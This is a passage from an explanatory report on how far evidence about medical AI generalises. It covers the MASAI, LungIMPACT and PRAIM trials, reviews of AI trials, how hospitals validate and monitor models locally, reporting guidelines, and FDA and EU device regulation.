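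If the two groups had the same underlying number of cancers, about 65 in the control group were still undiagnosed after two years. Some of these will turn up at later screening rounds, and finding similar cancers early may have helped women in the AI group. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those is overdiagnosis, which leads to unnecessary treatment. Detecting either kind raises sensitivity. Even if each group had had 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would have been about 78%. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told The ASCO Post that further screening rounds and studies of cost-effectiveness would help establish the long-term benefits and risks.

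The supported conclusion is still valuable because a programme short of radiologists can cut its reading work by nearly half with no increase in false alarms, and its interval cancer rate is unlikely to rise by more than about a fifth.

### Faster X-ray reports, the same wait for a CT scan

LungIMPACT tested whether AI can speed up the diagnosis of lung cancer by moving suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue. The software was Qure.ai's qXR version 4.0, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*. It read X-rays that general practitioners had requested at five NHS trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals.

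The researchers randomised days instead of patients. On intervention days, the software alerted staff to suspicious X-rays so that they could report on them first. On the other days, staff reported on X-rays in the usual order. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), states that staff could see the software's findings on every X-ray when they wrote their reports, on both kinds of day. The trial therefore measures the effect of reordering the queue, and can't show whether the software helps people read X-rays.

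Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. The reporting times in the table come from *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*, by University College London Hospitals (UCLH), which led the trial.

| Median time to | With prioritisation | Without prioritisation |
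|---|---|---|
| Report on the X-ray | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| Urgent referral for lung cancer | 14 days | 15 days |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Diagnosis of lung cancer | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

The median wait for a CT scan is longer than the median wait for a diagnosis because the first covers all 13,347 people who had a CT and the second covers only the 558 who had lung cancer. Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. The ratio of the average times to CT was 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02), which makes a reduction of more than about 7% unlikely. The evidence on time to diagnosis is weaker because, with only 558 patients, the data are compatible with a change of about 16% in either direction.

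The 13 hours saved before the report were lost in the steps that followed. Once a radiologist has reported a suspicious X-ray, someone has to tell the patient, book the CT scan, find a clinic appointment and bring the case to a meeting of specialists. In UCLH's statement, the principal investigator, Nick Woznitza, identifies these steps as the bottleneck. Even if the full 13 hours had carried through to the scan, the median wait of 53 days would have fallen by only about 1%.

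The registered design was more ambitious, with some patients waiting at the hospital while staff checked the X-ray and then having a CT on the same visit. But the median time to the report was 34 hours, so the typical patient had gone home long before anyone read the X-ray. Staff did only 172 CT scans on the day of the X-ray and 477 within 72 hours, the NHS standard for a suspicious X-ray. Most people with a chest X-ray never need a CT, so the 2,766 CTs done within two weeks are a better denominator than the 93,326 X-rays, and only 17% of them met the 72-hour limit. At a hospital that could routinely meet the limit, a saving of 13 hours would be 18% of a 72-hour wait.

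Interviews at the five trusts explain why the bottleneck was hard to remove. Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, found that one department already offered same-day CT scans before the software arrived, so it had little to gain. At another, a radiologist said that scanning one patient today means postponing someone else. Staff tended to follow the software's flags even when they suspected a false alarm, because they would be accountable for a missed cancer. More flags could therefore lead to more requests for CT scans that the hospital has no capacity to do.

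The trial's sites were probably not typical either. The researchers had planned for eight trusts and 150,000 X-rays. Stavropoulou and colleagues mention two sites that were due to use the software but decided against it. The five that remained had the staff and computer systems to take part, so poorer results elsewhere would not be surprising.

Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals shouldn't use AI to reorder the queue "in this context", meaning X-rays requested by British general practitioners. That claim stays within the evidence. AuntMinnie's headline that AI "fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis" omits the context, and a reader might take it to cover every use of AI on chest X-rays. The trial's results suggest another possible use, as a check on radiologists' reports. In 53 of the 558 patients with cancer, the software had flagged the X-ray but the radiologist's report had not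 identified an abnormality. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, against 38 days when both had identified an abnormality. Some might have been diagnosed earlier if someone had acted on the flag. But the software and the reports disagreed on 30% of all X-rays, and expert reviewers found something that needed action in only 24% of those disagreements. Acting on every flag would therefore have downsides, which LungIMPACT did not weigh against the benefits.

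LungIMPACT found a change in how staff worked but none in patients' outcomes. The Thai eye-screening study did not reach the patient-outcome level of Fryback and Thornbury's hierarchy. UCLH reports that the LungIMPACT researchers now want a confirmed AI flag to trigger the CT booking and specialist referral before the patient leaves the department. This proposal is reasonable given where the time was lost, but LungIMPACT did not test it.

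### When radiologists choose whether to use the AI

PRAIM, a study of Germany's breast screening programme, was prospective and much larger than MASAI but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each radiologist could use either their usual software or a viewer with AI from Vara, a company with staff among the researchers. The AI viewer marked mammograms that looked clearly normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the viewer displayed a warning, called the safety net. A woman counted as part of the AI group if at least one of her radiologists submitted the report through the AI viewer.

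The radiologists chose case by case whether to use the AI viewer, and they could see the "normal" tags in their worklist beforehand. Some read all the tagged mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a zoom function they wanted. As a result, the control group had more of the difficult cases.

This habit can badly distort the comparison. Suppose 10,000 mammograms include 60 cancers, and the AI tags 6,000 as normal, none of them with cancer. Radiologists use the AI viewer for 4,000 of the tagged mammograms and for 2,000 of the other 4,000. Even if the AI has no effect and radiologists find every cancer, the AI group has 30 cancers among 6,000 women (5 per 1,000) and the control group has 30 among 4,000 (7.5 per 1,000), so the AI would appear to lower the detection rate by a third.

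Eisemann and colleagues discovered the problem during the study and changed their analysis plan. They estimated the probability that each mammogram would be in the AI group, based on its tag and on which radiologists read it. They then weighted each mammogram by its probability of being in the other group. If a pair of radiologists used the AI for 95 of 100 mammograms, each of the 95 counts for 0.05 and each of the other five for 0.95, so each group has a total weight of 4.75. A pair that used it for 50 of 100 contributes 25 to each group, so the result mainly describes radiologists who often read both with and without the AI.

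| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, simple count | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, after weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Women recalled, simple count | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Women recalled, after weighting | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The weighting more than doubled the apparent gain in detection and turned a rise in recalls into a slight fall. The weighted figures may still be right, since the simple counts are certainly biased. But the main finding, more cancers detected without more recalls, appears only after the adjustment, whereas MASAI's results come from directly comparing two randomised groups.

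The adjustment can also only correct for what the researchers recorded. If a radiologist opened an untagged mammogram, found it difficult and switched software, the data included only the switch. The researchers checked for leftover bias by repeating the analysis with a dummy intervention that should have had no effect. It appeared to raise detection by 0.8%, with a confidence interval from −9.9% to +11.6%. This makes large errors less likely, but the result is also consistent with a leftover bias of several percent.

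PRAIM also provides less evidence about benefit. Of the one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, 0.6 per 1,000 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never spread. Invasive cancers increased by 0.4 per 1,000, and the confidence interval included zero. The researchers had not yet counted interval cancers, so they couldn't check whether earlier detection prevented any.

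They also calculated that if no radiologist had read the mammograms tagged as normal, the reading workload would have fallen by 56.7%. Radiologists did read them, so this figure is simulated and can't show how they would behave if they saw only the suspicious mammograms, among which cancer would be more than twice as common.

### How far the results travel

In the Lund University announcement, Lång says she expects MASAI's method to have "a general international impact in countries that use mammography screening". The trial's number of readers, screening interval and software version limit how far its results apply elsewhere.

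Two radiologists read each mammogram in MASAI's control group, whereas one usually does in the United States. The MASAI rule takes about 1.1 readings per woman, so although it cut reading by 44% in the trial, it would add about 12% at an American clinic. AI might still help a single reader more than a pair, because a single reader has no colleague to catch what they miss. MASAI had no group in which one radiologist read without AI, so it doesn't provide an estimate of that benefit. Eisemann and colleagues apply PRAIM's findings only to similar double-reading programmes, although they also call for widespread adoption.

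Women in the Swedish MASAI trial had about two years of follow-up after a normal result. The British programme invites women every three years, which gives a missed cancer another year to grow and cause symptoms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from the British programme, with 39 months of follow-up. The first reader's sensitivity was 43.7% and the AI's was 54.1%, both far below the 73.8% for standard reading in MASAI. Standard reading used two readers, which explains some of the gap, but more cancers are also counted as missed over a longer follow-up, so the Swedish and British figures aren't directly comparable.

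In the same study, researchers then ran Google's system at 12 British sites on 9,266 live cases without letting it influence care. The mix of cases or images differed enough from the earlier data that they had to reset the threshold. Under a rule like MASAI's, where the score decides whether a woman gets one reader or two, such a shift would change how many women get a second reader. A programme that copied MASAI's rule with an unsuitable threshold would be running a different intervention from the one in the trial.

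Software also changes faster than trials finish. MASAI finished screening women in December 2022 and published its main outcome in January 2026. During PRAIM's 20 months, Vara updated its product ten times and replaced the underlying AI models three times, so the study's result is an average over several versions. Whether a trial freezes the software or keeps updating it, a hospital gets no direct evidence about the version it will buy.

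*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* proposes running a new version of a model on the stored data of patients from an earlier trial. Where the new version gives the same result as the old one, staff would presumably have made the same decisions, so the recorded outcomes can be reused and a new trial can concentrate on patients for whom the versions disagree. This reasoning is sound if staff respond to each result on its own, but weaker if they respond to the overall pattern, as when a version that flags many more patients leads them to trust each flag less.

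### What randomised trials of AI usually measure

MASAI and LungIMPACT are unusual in their size and the outcomes they measured. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, reviewed 86 trials published between 2018 and November 2023. The median trial had 359 patients, 54 trials (63%) took place at a single centre, and 79 (92%) took place in a single country. Seventy trials (81%) reported a favourable main result, though publication bias may have raised that share.

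In 46 trials (54%), the main outcome was how well the system or its users detected or measured something. In 18 (21%), it was the management of care, such as how long patients' blood sugar stayed in the target range, and in seven (8%), it was clinicians' decisions. Only 15 trials (17%) had patients' behaviour or symptoms as the main outcome. Even if every trial of care management also counts as measuring a benefit to patients, the share of trials that did so is 38%.

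Gastroenterology dominates the sample, with 37 trials, all testing software that helps doctors spot abnormalities on live video. Four research groups or companies ran 24 of them. Finding more growths in the bowel may prevent cancer, but a trial that only counts the growths found does not test whether cancer rates fall.

Later reviews show similar patterns in other fields. Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, found 31 trials, 58% of them at several centres. AI significantly improved the main outcome in 22 trials, but most of these outcomes were steps in care rather than events such as heart attacks. Patients had about a quarter fewer major heart events when doctors used AI that interprets images or heart tracings (confidence interval 4% to 42% fewer), but Ong and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence across the review's outcomes as low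 or very low.

The 31 trials include about 1.69 million patients, but a single British trial of AI stethoscopes supplied 92% of them. It gave clinicians the stethoscopes and training to use them in routine care, and found no significant difference in new diagnoses of heart failure (rate ratio 0.94, confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). An earlier Nigerian trial found that an AI stethoscope roughly doubled the odds of identifying a weak heart in 1,195 women during or after pregnancy. The two trials differed in patients, setting and outcome, so they don't contradict each other, but they show why it would be too broad to conclude from the Nigerian result that AI stethoscopes improve the detection of heart failure.

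Summaries of trials can also overgeneralise. In *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026) say that Han and colleagues' review found improved "clinical outcomes" in most trials. That is true only because Ceccarelli and colleagues count diagnostic accuracy as a clinical outcome. A reader who takes the phrase to mean healthier patients will considerably overestimate the evidence for patient benefit. In Ceccarelli and colleagues' own review of 54 trials, 40 (74%) had positive results, but the reviewers considered how each trial's authors interpreted their findings, so spin could have affected the count.

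A company that says its medical AI product is "in clinical trials" may not mean a randomised trial, or even a study in which the AI can affect care. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to classify 8,532 AI studies on the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov up to April 2026. Only 30.5% were randomised. A separate classification by stage of development found 38% at testing on past data and 21% at silent testing on live patients, and the AI cannot affect anyone's care at either stage.

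Ceccarelli and colleagues also report that no two of their 54 trials tested the same AI system in the same clinical context. Without such repeats, researchers can't estimate how much a system's benefit varies between hospitals, just as they can't tell from a single external validation how much its accuracy varies.

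## The evidence each kind of claim needs

A claim about a medical AI model can be about its score on one archive, its accuracy at one hospital or its effect on patients in many countries. The table lists five claims, roughly from weakest to strongest, with the evidence that would justify each.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Works on this dataset | A hold-out test on patients who played no part in building the model, with a confidence interval |
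| Works at hospitals like these | Tests of the unchanged model at several hospitals, on consecutive patients and at a threshold fixed in advance, with a separate result for each hospital |
| Works at this hospital now | A test on the hospital's own recent patients, then a silent trial, then monitoring for as long as the model is in use |
| Improves care here | A comparison, preferably randomised, of care with and without the model at this hospital |
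| Improves care widely | Randomised trials at many hospitals of different kinds, with outcomes that matter to patients |

The table's order is approximate. "Works at this hospital now" covers fewer patients than "works at hospitals like these", and a hospital can establish it without knowing how the model performs elsewhere. It comes later because staff need evidence for it before they can rely on the model for their own patients.

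The pneumonia model from hospital A can illustrate all five claims, using invented results. Its hold-out test justifies only the narrow sentence quoted earlier, which gives the model's counts on 1,000 X-rays from hospital A. The developers should add the dates of the X-rays and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, which is 82% to 95%. If they had tried several versions on those X-rays and kept the best, they would also have to report how many they tried.

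### Accuracy at similar hospitals

Before developers can claim that a model works at similar hospitals, they have to define "similar", for example as English general hospitals that X-ray adults in emergency departments. They then need test cases that represent those patients. *Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets* (Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues, 2022) sets out 15 principles for building test sets. It draws on 18 earlier documents and on a task group of the UK National Screening Committee, which funded the work. The principles concern screening programmes, but most apply equally to the pneumonia model.

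Developers should include patients consecutively or at random. If they pick clear pneumonias and clearly healthy lungs, they leave out the ambiguous X-rays on which the model is most likely to fail. Consecutive sampling is impractical for a rare disease, so Chalkidou and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, including every consecutive patient with the disease and a random sample of those without it. Developers then have to recalculate, at the real prevalence, what share of the model's flags are correct.

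The test set should also contain poor images, and the results should include the share that the software could not analyse. A test on archived images can understate this share, because a radiographer may repeat a blurred X-ray until it is readable and the hospital may store only the last attempt.

The right reference standard depends on what the model is for. If hospitals want it to catch pneumonias that radiologists miss, the radiologists' reports are no use, because every missed pneumonia would count as healthy. The developers would need CT scans or a record of what happened to the patients later. The threshold for a positive result also depends on the model's purpose, and Chalkidou and colleagues want researchers to justify it, set it before the test and publish the full counts of correct and incorrect results.

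They also want a sample size calculation, which only two of 171 papers in earlier reviews of imaging AI had provided. The simplest version gives the number of diseased cases needed to estimate sensitivity within a chosen margin:

n = 1.96² × S × (1 − S) / d²

Here S is the expected sensitivity and d is the margin. For a sensitivity of 85% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 196. A hospital where 10% of X-rays show pneumonia would need about 2,000 consecutive X-rays to collect that many cases, and a clinic where 1% do would need about 20,000.

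Suppose the developers freeze the model and its threshold and test it at ten such hospitals, each with 200 pneumonia cases. The sensitivities are 91%, 90%, 89%, 88%, 87%, 86%, 85%, 83%, 80% and 71%. Reporting only the pooled figure of 85% would hide the hospital where the model misses 29 of every 100 cases. The between-site model described earlier, calculated on the log-odds scale, gives a 95% prediction interval of about 71% to 94% for sensitivity at the next similar hospital.

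The developers can now write: "At ten English general hospitals that played no part in the model's development, its sensitivity for pneumonia in adults averaged 85% and ranged from 71% to 91%. We expect it to be between 71% and 94% at a similar hospital." They would report specificity in the same way. They should keep the worst hospital in the average even if they can explain its result, unless they also exclude hospitals of that kind from the claim.

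### Accuracy at one hospital

The model could miss anywhere from 6 to 29 of every 100 pneumonias, so a hospital deciding whether to buy it needs a narrower range, which local validation supplies. Suppose hospital F runs the model on its latest 2,000 adult chest X-rays, taken over ten weeks. The model flags 164 of the 200 X-rays that show pneumonia, a sensitivity of 82% (95% confidence interval 76% to 87%). It also flags 216 of the other 1,800, so its specificity is 88%.

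Many hospitals would struggle to label 2,000 X-rays. In 2022, Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, in *The Challenge Dataset*, described a method that takes about 400. They tried it at a group of community hospitals in Ontario that was considering a commercial product for sorting normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. The dataset contained the 250 most recent X-rays and 160 chosen to be difficult:

| Type of X-ray | Number | Purpose |
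|---|---|---|
| Most recent | 250 | Measure overall accuracy on local patients |
| Poor quality | 40 | Check whether bad images mislead the model |
| Critical findings | 40 | Check for dangerous misses |
| Unusual findings | 20 | Test conditions that are rare in training data |
| A single finding | 20 | Test X-rays with only one abnormality |
| Collapsed lung, half with a chest tube | 40 | Check whether the model relies on the tube as a shortcut |

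The sample sizes come from a power calculation. If a model's true sensitivity is 95%, testing it on 68 abnormal X-rays gives an 80% chance of showing that its sensitivity is above 85%. The same chance of showing that it is above 90% requires 203 abnormal X-rays.

The vendor had reported a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 93.4%. On the 250 recent X-rays, the product's sensitivity was 75.2% (95% confidence interval 66.8% to 82.4%) and its specificity was 82.9% (75.1% to 89.1%). It missed about one abnormal X-ray in four, compared with the one in 24 implied by the vendor's figure. Its sensitivity on critical, unusual and single findings was only 50% to 52.5%, although 20 cases are too few to measure this closely, since a result of 10 out of 20 is compatible with a true sensitivity of 27% to 73%. A radiologist who reviewed the errors found that the product had missed an obvious case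 of air in the centre of the chest, which can be a surgical emergency.

Part of the shortfall may arise because the product looks for ten conditions of the lungs, their lining and the centre of the chest, whereas the hospital counted any abnormality in the report. The local figure is still the relevant one for this hospital, which wanted to sort all abnormal X-rays from normal ones, but it is weaker evidence that the vendor's figure was wrong.

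Sanayei and colleagues estimate that radiologists could have collected 96% of the cases during a year of routine work. They suggest that a site can collect about 1% of its annual volume, since their 400 cases came from about 40,000 X-rays a year, but they haven't checked this rate at other sites. At that rate, a hospital with 10,000 X-rays a year would need about four years to collect 400. The difficult cases would cause most of the delay, because the hospital could collect 250 ordinary X-rays in less than two weeks. The researchers acknowledge that such a small dataset can't detect modest losses or replace a larger external validation.

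### Silent trials and monitoring

A silent trial, which runs the software on incoming X-rays but hides its output from staff, can show whether the live system works, which a test on stored X-rays can't. Suppose hospital F runs one and discovers that 6% of X-rays, all from a portable machine, never reach the software. If those X-rays include the usual share of pneumonias, the model catches 77% of all pneumonias instead of 82%. The hospital repairs the connection, runs the trial for another ten weeks and finds that the model again catches 82%.

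The hospital can now write: "Among 2,000 consecutive adult chest X-rays at hospital F between March and May 2026, the model flagged 164 of the 200 with pneumonia and 216 of the 1,800 without it." The claim includes the dates because a new X-ray machine in June could change the model's performance.

The easiest way to monitor the model after that is to count its flags. Hospital F takes about 200 X-rays a week and should expect about 38 flags. Chance alone would rarely take the weekly count below 21 or above 55. Suppose a new machine produces paler images, and sensitivity falls to 60% while the share of false alarms among healthy patients falls from 12% to 4%. The weekly count drops to about 19, and staff can investigate. But if the model gets worse only at detecting faint pneumonias and its sensitivity falls to 70%, the count drops from 38 to 36, which nobody would notice.

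The hospital therefore also needs to check a sample of X-rays against a reference standard at regular intervals, including some that the model did not flag. Whoever labels them should not see the model's output, because it may bias their labels. At 20 pneumonias a week, collecting 200 takes ten weeks, so a serious loss of sensitivity could go undetected for months.

Software updates need checking too, and a hospital that keeps its 2,000 labelled X-rays can run each new version on them within hours. Chalkidou and colleagues advise using a test set only a limited number of times on versions of the same system, because picking the version that scores best inflates the result. This risk is lower when the hospital checks a version the vendor has already chosen, provided the vendor never sees the X-rays.

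### Better care

To find out whether the model improves care, hospital F has to compare patients whose doctors see its output with similar patients whose doctors don't. Suppose the hospital randomly assigns patients when a doctor requests the X-ray, and a panel that doesn't know which group each patient was in decides afterwards who had pneumonia. The main outcome is whether patients with pneumonia get antibiotics within four hours. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%, the trial needs about 360 patients with pneumonia in each group, which hospital F would see in roughly eight months. The trial should also count antibiotics given to people without pneumonia, since more than half of the model's flags are false alarms.

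If the trial succeeds, the hospital can write: "At hospital F in 2027, 70% of patients with pneumonia received antibiotics within four hours when doctors saw the model's output, against 60% when they did not." It still can't claim that fewer patients died. Detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 8% would take about 3,200 patients with pneumonia in each group. Hospital F would need six years to treat enough patients, and the software would probably have changed by then.

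A claim that a model improves care in general needs a study at many hospitals, both to enrol enough patients and to measure how much the benefit varies. The strongest claim might be: "In a randomised trial at 40 hospitals in three countries, 8% of adults with pneumonia died within 30 days when doctors used version 2 of the model, against 10% when they did not, and the benefit was similar at large and small hospitals." Even this claim covers only version 2 and only adults. Evidence this strong is rare, as the trials described earlier show.

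Not every hospital has to repeat such a trial. A hospital can reasonably expect a similar benefit if local validation shows similar accuracy, its staff respond to flags the same way and its usual care resembles that of the trial's control group. The last condition is easy to overlook. If hospital F already gives 95% of patients antibiotics within four hours, even an accurate model has almost nothing to improve.

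### Repeated local tests or general models

Some researchers think the search for general models is a mistake. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) argue in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* that journals and vendors value broad applicability too highly, and that systems built to work everywhere often perform poorly at many sites. They imagine a specialist hospital with a model that predicts which patients will catch a contagious bowel infection. The model works there but fails at a rural partner hospital, because only the specialist hospital has a programme that controls antibiotic use. The specialist hospital can reasonably keep using the model despite this failure.

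They suggest asking how, when and why a model works, for example whether it depends on measurements that hospitals take differently. They concede that broad use may be feasible for some imaging tasks, such as detecting diabetic eye disease, and that training on data from several centres may produce more general models. They also accept that only such data can show whether a model transfers to a new institution.

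Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, propose replacing external validation with "recurring local validation". Before using a model, a hospital would test it on its own past data. It would then run the model without using its output in patient care, adjust it using the data collected, and repeat the test regularly. The idea comes from software engineering, where companies routinely monitor and update models in use.

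Youssef and colleagues' main argument concerns models with "operational inputs", meaning data about how staff deliver care, such as which tests doctors order. Practice differs between hospitals, so these models can't be expected to transfer. They would doubt a result showing that a model for predicting readmission to hospital worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They add that external datasets are often chosen for convenience, and that a good AUC on them doesn't show that a model is useful. They conclude that external validation is insufficient and may not be necessary.

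The argument is convincing for the sepsis models, which learned from doctors' orders. Epic's second version, which hospitals can retrain, did better than the first, but Epic also changed the definition of sepsis, so retraining may account for only part of the gain. The argument is weaker for a pneumonia model that uses only the X-ray, since a dense pneumonia looks much the same in Durham and Mumbai, but machines, labels and patients still differ enough between hospitals to justify a local test. There are good reasons to think hospitals also need external validation.

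Small hospitals have little data and few staff to label it. Youssef and colleagues reply that even a small amount of local data is valuable, and that a silent pilot can generate it where no past data exist. Suppose a small hospital finds only 30 pneumonias, of which the model flags 21. The sensitivity is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 85%, too wide to base a decision on. If the hospital resembles the ten English ones, it can combine its result with theirs, weighting each by its precision. The estimate becomes 79%, with an interval of about 68% to 87%. The external validation therefore makes the small local test much more useful.

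Even large hospitals see too few cases of a rare disease to test a model well. A hospital that sees five cases of air in the centre of the chest each year would need more than 13 years to collect 68. If the model flagged all five cases from one year, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 48%. Only data from many hospitals can support a claim about such a condition.

Local adaptation also makes results harder to compare. If every hospital retrains the model and sets its own threshold, each runs a different system, and a fault found at one may not exist at another. Hospitals could limit the problem by agreeing on definitions and reporting results for both the original and adapted versions. Otherwise, they can't pool their results, and other hospitals considering the model learn little from them.

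External validation therefore helps a hospital choose which model is worth testing, while local validation helps it decide whether to use that model. Youssef and colleagues are right that external validation can't replace local validation, but their case that hospitals can skip external validation is much weaker.

### Reporting guidelines

Five guidelines cover most of this evidence. Four set out what authors should report, and the fifth, PROBAST+AI, helps reviewers judge how far to trust a study.

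| Guideline | Type of study | Items that bear on generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Prediction models | Number and location of centres; how well the data represent the target population; reasons for the sample size; any variation in performance between hospitals |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Prediction models, as judged by reviewers | Risk of bias; whether patients, inputs and outcome match the intended use |
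| STARD-AI (2025) | Diagnostic accuracy | How researchers selected patients and divided the data; whether they set the threshold in advance; limits on generalisability |
| CLAIM (2020, updated 2024) | AI for medical images | Whether training and test sets share patients; patients' characteristics in each set; testing on external data; analysis of errors |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early use in live care | Setting, users and software version; errors; how often users followed the output |

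None of the four reporting guidelines obliges researchers to test a model at more than one hospital. Researchers who use a single hospital can comply in full as long as they report that they did. With PROBAST+AI, reviewers also judge applicability, so they can mark down a technically sound study whose patients don't match the model's intended use.

CLAIM, the oldest of the five, has the best evidence on adherence. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) combines earlier reviewers' ratings of 421 imaging studies. The median study reported 68% of the items that applied to it. Eleven items were missing from at least half of the papers they applied to. They included the reasons for the sample size, measures of uncertainty such as confidence intervals, the patients' characteristics in each dataset and an analysis of the model's errors. Readers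 need all of these to judge whether a result might carry over to their own hospital.

Compliance was higher in papers published after CLAIM appeared in 2020 than in earlier ones (p = 0.004), but it didn't keep rising. Papers became less likely over time to report the model's implications for practice, including its intended use. The ratings are uncertain, since only three of the 28 reviews with several readers measured how well those readers agreed.

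Most of the surveys described earlier cover papers from 2023 or earlier, so they can't show whether TRIPOD+AI, PROBAST+AI or STARD-AI has helped. A journal could probably do more by checking a few items itself, such as whether the abstract names the hospitals, than by asking authors to submit a completed checklist.

### What regulators require in the United States

Most AI devices reach the American market by the 510(k) route, by showing equivalence to an existing device. The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices, published in January 2025, contains fuller recommendations on test data and monitoring after sale, but manufacturers don't have to follow it. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that finalising the guidance was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months.

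Rules for updates are further along. Under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes to its software and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The plan can cover changes that differ between hospitals, so it offers a legal route to the local adaptation that Youssef and colleagues propose.

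Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to it, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. This system is poorly suited to detecting a gradual loss of accuracy. If the pneumonia model begins to miss 30 cases in 100 instead of 18, each extra miss looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis, and staff have no reason to report it.

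*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that regulators have no central way to track how the more than 1,600 authorised AI devices perform in use, and that the FDA has awarded a contract to build one. In August, the FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper creates no new obligations.

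### What regulators require in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires manufacturers to show, with clinical evidence, that a device performs as intended under normal conditions of use. For most diagnostic software, a notified body (an independent organisation that assesses products) reviews this evidence before the product can carry a CE mark. After sale, manufacturers must keep collecting data on safety and performance and report serious incidents. In the European Society of Radiology recommendations *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*, Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues (2025) note that the legal duty rests mainly with software providers, although regulators expect radiologists to contribute. They also found that many radiologists don't know the rules well.

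The EU's AI Act adds a second set of requirements. Lawmakers debated whether it should apply in full to medical devices. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a political agreement in May 2026 settled the question, and AI medical devices remain "high-risk". The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets the European Commission limit the AI Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, says manufacturers will still go through one integrated assessment covering both sets of rules.

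These high-risk rules don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By October 2026, only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. Once the rules apply, developers will have to use data suited to the geographical and clinical setting where they intend the system to work. Hospitals will have to follow the manufacturer's instructions and monitor the system in use.

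American and European rules do not require a manufacturer to test a device at every hospital that buys it, so FDA clearance or a CE mark is not evidence that a model works at a particular hospital now. The hospital has to obtain that evidence itself or ask the vendor for it.

The European rules could change again. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the MDR. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, it also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act under which most of the Act's requirements would no longer apply to them directly. The 2026 amendments did not make this move. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the European Parliament would vote in December on simplifying the MDR.
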